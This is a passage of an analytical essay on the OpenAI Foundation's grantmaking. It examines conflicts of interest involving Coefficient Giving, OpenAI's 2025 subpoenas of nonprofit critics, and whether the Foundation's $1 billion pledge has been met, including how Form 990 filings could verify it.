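Whether a group should accept the Foundation's money depends on its work. A hospital or a farming charity can accept the money if it keeps control of its decisions. A group whose main job is to judge OpenAI should keep the Foundation's share of its income small or take the money through a fund that someone else runs. It should also disclose the grant in every report about OpenAI, which Epoch AI failed to do.

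### The link to Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving is one of the few funders of comparable size. It was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, about half of it to global health charities, according to The Next Web. Trefethen's move to the Foundation attracted attention because of Coefficient Giving's connection with effective altruism.

One commenter on *$1 billion is not enough*, a forum post urging the Foundation to spend faster, saw the hire not as political but only as proof that the Foundation could recruit experienced grantmakers. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, sounded relaxed in Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, saying that Coefficient and the Foundation overlapped in several areas and compared notes.

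The hire is weak evidence that either side has captured the other, since Trefethen runs health grants. But Coefficient isn't neutral, because Dustin Moskovitz, one of its main donors, was an early investor in OpenAI's rival Anthropic. Berger told Semafor, "We’re definitely not the Anthropic Foundation."

Coefficient has useful experience with conflicts of interest. In 2017, when it was called Open Philanthropy, it gave OpenAI $30 million, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy disclosed in the grant announcement that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised it and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. The disclosure let readers judge the grant for themselves, though it didn't remove the conflict. Open Philanthropy also published a summary of its conflict of interest policy, with a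 section on investigating and recommending grants. The OpenAI Foundation could copy both practices.

Redwood Research could investigate the Hugging Face attack without OpenAI's money because Coefficient supports it. But if Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation came to agree on which safety groups deserved money, a group that lost the confidence of one might have no other source of money.

### The subpoenas of 2025

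Many charities will judge the Foundation's independence partly by how OpenAI has treated its critics. In 2025 OpenAI's lawyers subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits, according to Particle News' *OpenAI's subpoenas draw backlash from nonprofits in Musk lawsuit*. The lawyers asked who funded each group and sought all its communications mentioning Musk, Meta or Mark Zuckerberg. Six of the seven had no part in Musk's lawsuit, and the other had only filed a supporting brief.

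Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15* quotes Nathan Calvin of Encode, who wrote that a sheriff's deputy arrived with a subpoena from OpenAI as Calvin and his wife sat down to dinner. Calvin said OpenAI wanted all his private communications about SB 53, a California law on AI transparency and whistleblowers that Encode had helped draft. He called the demand intimidation and denied that Musk funded Encode.

Another recipient was The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies and had published a long report on OpenAI. Field (2025) reported in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* that the project's founder, Tyler Johnston, was its only employee. Targeted groups told reporters that insurers had refused to cover them and that the legal work had slowed them down.

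Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, rejected the charge of intimidation. He said Encode had sided with Musk and OpenAI wanted to know whether competitors were behind its critics, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. He added that using a sheriff to deliver a subpoena was standard and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53, only suggested ways to align it with other standards. Krietzberg (2025) wrote in *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield* that Kwon presented the subpoenas as routine fact-finding.

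Kwon's explanation accounts for part of what OpenAI did. Parties to a lawsuit often demand documents from outsiders, and Musk had a commercial reason to support OpenAI's critics, so asking Encode about him was reasonable. It is much harder to see why OpenAI needed Calvin's private messages about a state law, or why it pursued so many groups outside the case. OpenAI does not appear to have published evidence that Musk funded any of them. Some of its employees publicly questioned the tactic, including Joshua Achiam, then its head of mission alignment, who wrote that "this doesn't seem great".

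The nonprofit was itself a defendant in Musk's lawsuit, so the Foundation can't dismiss the subpoenas as purely the company's business. OpenAI served Johnston in August 2025 and invited local charities to apply to the People-First AI Fund the next month. A small charity that knew about both might keep any criticism to itself, even if nobody at the Foundation wanted that.

The Foundation could reduce this fear by promising in writing that criticism of OpenAI will not affect an application. Outsiders can also look for evidence by comparing its grantees with the organizations that signed petitions against the restructuring. It would be reassuring if several of those critics had received grants, but if none had, that would prove little because some may never have applied.

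## Checking whether the $1 billion has been given

According to news reports in early December 2026, the OpenAI Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants, almost four months before the pledge's year ends. The Foundation does not appear to have defined what counts as "investing" the money, so it is unclear whether approving the grants keeps the promise.

### Announced, approved or disbursed?

Taylor published the pledge on 24 March 2026 and wrote of "the next year", so the period fairly clearly runs to late March 2027.

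"Invest" is harder to define, because a grant could count when the Foundation announces it, when it approves it by committing to pay, or when it disburses the money. The same grant can give a different figure under each definition. Suppose that in September 2026 the Foundation announces $60 million for a research center over four years. Its board approves an agreement for the first three years, worth $45 million, and postpones a decision on the fourth until it has seen some results. The Foundation then pays $15 million every October.

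| Reading of "invest" | What counts by late March 2027 |
|---|---|
| Announced | $60 million |
| Approved | $45 million |
| Disbursed | $15 million |

If every grant followed this pattern, $1 billion in approvals would mean about $1.33 billion in announcements but only $333 million in payments. To pay out $1 billion in the first year, the Foundation would have to approve $3 billion.

The fairest test is probably whether the Foundation has approved $1 billion in grants. Once the Foundation has signed an agreement, a laboratory can hire people and order equipment, even if the money arrives in installments. Counting payments instead would favor short grants, which are often harder for recipients to plan around. A test based on announcements would be too easy to pass, because a foundation can announce a budget before choosing any recipients.

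There is still a reasonable case for counting payments. Beaty took "invest" to mean "grant", and many readers would take a grant to mean money leaving the Foundation. Payments are also the right figure to compare with the 5% rule, since a private foundation generally meets that rule with money it has paid, not promised. The $1 billion is 0.6% of the Foundation's assets at the end of 2025, but $300 million in payments would be less than 0.2%.

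### Adding up the announcements

The table lists the sums the Foundation has announced or given out since about the time of the pledge. Judging by the order of posts on *Nyheder*, the Danish version of the Foundation's news page, the farm forecasts came shortly before the medical data grants of 15 September.

| Date in 2026 | Purpose | Sum | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | Last part of the first People-First AI Fund | $9.5 million | Whether it counts, since OpenAI promised it in 2025 |
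| April | Alzheimer's research | Over $100 million | The amount for each institution |
| May | Jobs and Economic Futures | $250 million | Whether anyone has received a grant |
| June | AI resilience | Over $130 million | Almost all the recipients |
| Summer | Hepatitis C | $100 million | How much the Foundation has paid |
| September | Farm forecasts | $60 million | How much the Foundation has paid |
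| 15 September | Open medical data | Over $125 million | Who receives most of the money |
| Second half of September | AI by voice | Unclear | The budget and who pays |
| 1 October | Second People-First AI Fund | $50 million | How much the Foundation has paid |
| October | Cities Deliver | Up to $50 million | The Rockefeller Foundation's share |

The known sums come to about $575 million, excluding the jobs money and Cities Deliver. The total rises to roughly $640 million if the Foundation pays for all of Cities Deliver and SecureBio's $17.2 million was not part of the June round. Adding the $250 million for jobs would bring the total to between $825 million and $890 million, but that $250 million was a budget for a program with no named grantees.

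The Foundation announced some of these grants before it had finished making them. Trefethen and Zaremba both wrote that they were still finalizing theirs, and Cities Deliver accepted applications until 29 November. Some of the money may therefore count as announced but not yet approved.

Outsiders can match even less of the money to recipients. The two community rounds, the hepatitis C and farm grants, the University of North Carolina's $40 million and SecureBio's grant total about $277 million, just over a quarter of the $1 billion the Foundation has reportedly approved.

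### Where the $1 billion figure comes from

Gelonghui, a Chinese financial news service, reported on 4 December that the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grant commitments over the previous eight months and had paid out several hundred million dollars. Those eight months began around early April, shortly after Taylor's announcement, so nearly all the approvals should fall within the pledge's year.

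It is less clear who supplied the figures. The most likely source is a Foundation spokesperson, because Gelonghui's report gives the figures straight after a comment from one, but it doesn't explicitly attribute them to anyone. Another Chinese report attributes them to the Foundation's new tax return, which is almost certainly a mistake because the return covers 2025 and the eight months were all in 2026.

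The three Chinese reports appeared within about an hour, so they look like versions of one story and do not confirm each other. The original is probably a New York Times story. 凤凰网 credits the newspaper with obtaining the tax return and gives the same grant figures.

In its call for job applicants, the OpenAI Foundation reported good progress toward the goal but gave no total. The reported figure is plausible because the announcements already account for more than half of it, but the Foundation does not appear to have published a list that adds up to $1 billion.

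If the reports are right, the Foundation has met its goal months early by the approval test. The payment test would be much harder to meet. If the Foundation had paid $400 million in eight months, for example, it would have to pay the remaining $600 million in less than four, more than three times as fast.

### What could explain the gap?

Excluding the jobs money, the reported approvals exceed the announced grants by about $360 million to $425 million. If the Foundation had approved all $250 million for jobs, the gap would shrink to between $110 million and $175 million.

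Several items could fill part of the gap. Trefethen expected to make more Alzheimer's grants during 2026, the voice project may have a large budget, and three of the announced sums were minimums. Some recipients may also have grants that the Foundation has not announced. None of these items has a public figure, so the gap can't be reliably divided among them.

Some of the difference could also come from what the Foundation meant by "approved". Its board might approve a grant to a named university, or it might approve a program's whole budget and let staff choose the recipients later. In the second case, the jobs program's full budget could count as approved before any recipients were chosen. The news reports do not make clear which meaning the Foundation used.

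### When the tax returns will arrive

Aprill concludes that the Foundation is a public charity, so it files Form 990, the annual return that most large US charities must make public. A charity that uses the calendar year must file by 15 May of the following year but can request an automatic six-month extension, according to the IRS's *Annual exempt organization return*.

OpenAI has tended to use the extra time. Altman signed the 2024 return on 17 November 2025, which was the last permitted day since the 15th was a Saturday. The return for 2026 will probably appear in November 2027, about eight months after the pledge's year ends. Grants made between January and March 2027 belong in the next return, which may not appear until November 2028.

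No single return will cover exactly the pledge's year. The 2026 return will also include any grants from before 24 March, and its list of grants has no dates. The return should still be a good way to check the December reports, because all the reported approvals took place in 2026.

Audited accounts could arrive sooner. California requires most charities with revenue of at least $2 million to have an audit and make it available within nine months of the end of the year. The Foundation's revenue in 2024 was $691,271, and it had no audit. If it sold shares at a profit in 2026 to pay for its grants, its revenue would probably reach $2 million, and it would have to publish audited accounts by the end of September 2027.

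### What Form 990 can prove

The most useful part of the return is Schedule I, the list of US grantees. According to the IRS, a charity must list every domestic organization that received more than $5,000 from it in the year, with the organization's name and address and the amount and purpose of the grant. Cash goes in a separate column from other gifts, such as computing power, so readers could see how much of the Foundation's support was money.

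The 2024 return lists the grants OpenAI's nonprofit paid that year. About $4.9 million, or 65% of the total, went to "superalignment" research, a name shared with a safety team at the company. The nonprofit also paid $1 million toward the AI Safety Fund and $100,000 to Digital Green, which now shares in the $60 million for farm forecasts. News coverage often credits gifts to "OpenAI", but the return shows which ones came from the nonprofit.

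The form labels the totals "Grants and similar amounts paid", but they can include money the charity still owes. A charity that uses cash accounting reports a grant when it pays, while one that uses accrual accounting usually reports it when it makes a firm promise. The IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements* confirms that the amounts reported for grants abroad can include unpaid money and must follow the same accounting method as the rest of the return. The 2024 return includes accrued expenses, which suggests that the Foundation uses accrual accounting.

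If so, a reader can work out roughly how much it paid from two lines of the return:

cash paid = grants reported as expenses − increase in grants payable

"Grants payable" is the amount a charity has promised but not yet paid. If the Foundation reports $1 billion in grants and its grants payable rise from zero to $600 million, it has paid $400 million. That line is blank on the 2024 return.

Two accounting rules could make the reported total smaller than the amount approved. First, accountants record promises for later years at their present value. Formize, which provides online versions of tax forms, describes this rule for grants to individuals. At an interest rate of 5%, the $45 million grant from the earlier example would be recorded as about $43 million. Second, accountants leave out a grant that depends on a condition, such as a successful early trial, until the recipient meets it.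 So a total somewhat below $1 billion would not prove that the December reports were wrong.

### What Form 990 cannot prove

Schedule I gives little idea of what a grant is for. In 2024 OpenAI described one purpose as "Research to ensure AI Safety" and another as "OpenAI Foundation Day Grant". It also wrote that it "may" require a written agreement or regular reports from grantees, depending on the grant. Readers could not tell from this which grantees had to report or what they achieved.

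Some recipients will also be hard to find. The foundation reports grants to foreign organizations on a different schedule, which usually gives the region but not the recipient's name. When money passes through another organization, the list shows the first recipient, so AIM for Scale's share of the farm grants would probably appear under the University of Notre Dame.

The form is least useful for answering Mittendorf's question of whether OpenAI's products serve humanity. In the charitable accomplishments section of its 2024 return, OpenAI mentioned the video model Sora and the free release of the reasoning model o1-mini, both made by its for-profit side. Free access to a good model may well help people, but OpenAI chose and described these examples itself, and the form does not require evidence that the benefits outweighed any harm. Even a perfect record of $1 billion in grants would not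 show whether the products serve humanity.

### What to leave out of the total

Several sums are easy to add by mistake:

- Daybreak, the company's separate $1 billion cybersecurity program, and the company's own research grants, such as those on AI and teenagers.
- The $40.5 million in grants from December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) called them the largest outside philanthropic commitment by "the artificial intelligence giant", which shows how easily readers can confuse the Foundation with the company. They made up almost all of the $41 million that EconoTimes gives for the Foundation's grants in 2025.
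- The Rockefeller Foundation's share of Cities Deliver.
- Single grants that are already part of a larger round, such as the University of North Carolina's.
- The rest of the $25 billion commitment.

It is harder to decide whether spending on the Foundation's own programs, such as workshops and training, counts toward the $1 billion. It could fairly count, because the Foundation said it would invest through programs as well as grants. Rent and ordinary office costs should not count, because they help the Foundation operate without giving anyone else money or a service.

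### What the Foundation could publish now

The Foundation could answer most of these questions by publishing one spreadsheet that lists each grant's recipient, purpose, approval date, total amount, length and payments so far. Anyone could then add up the approvals and payments for the pledge's year. The spreadsheet could also mark the grants that count toward the $25 billion.

Private foundations must file a public tax return, Form 990-PF, that lists grants paid during the year separately from grants approved for future payment. The OpenAI Foundation does not have to use that form, but it could publish the same two lists. The Gates Foundation goes further, with a public database that gives the date, amount and length of its grants.

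On its 2024 return, OpenAI said it made none of its governing documents, conflict of interest policy or financial statements public "except as required by law". The OpenAI Foundation has since been more open about its community grants, naming every recipient on the day it announced the October round.

If naming a few recipients would expose them to hackers, the Foundation could combine their grants into one unnamed line that gives the number of grants and their total value. Readers could still check the sum.
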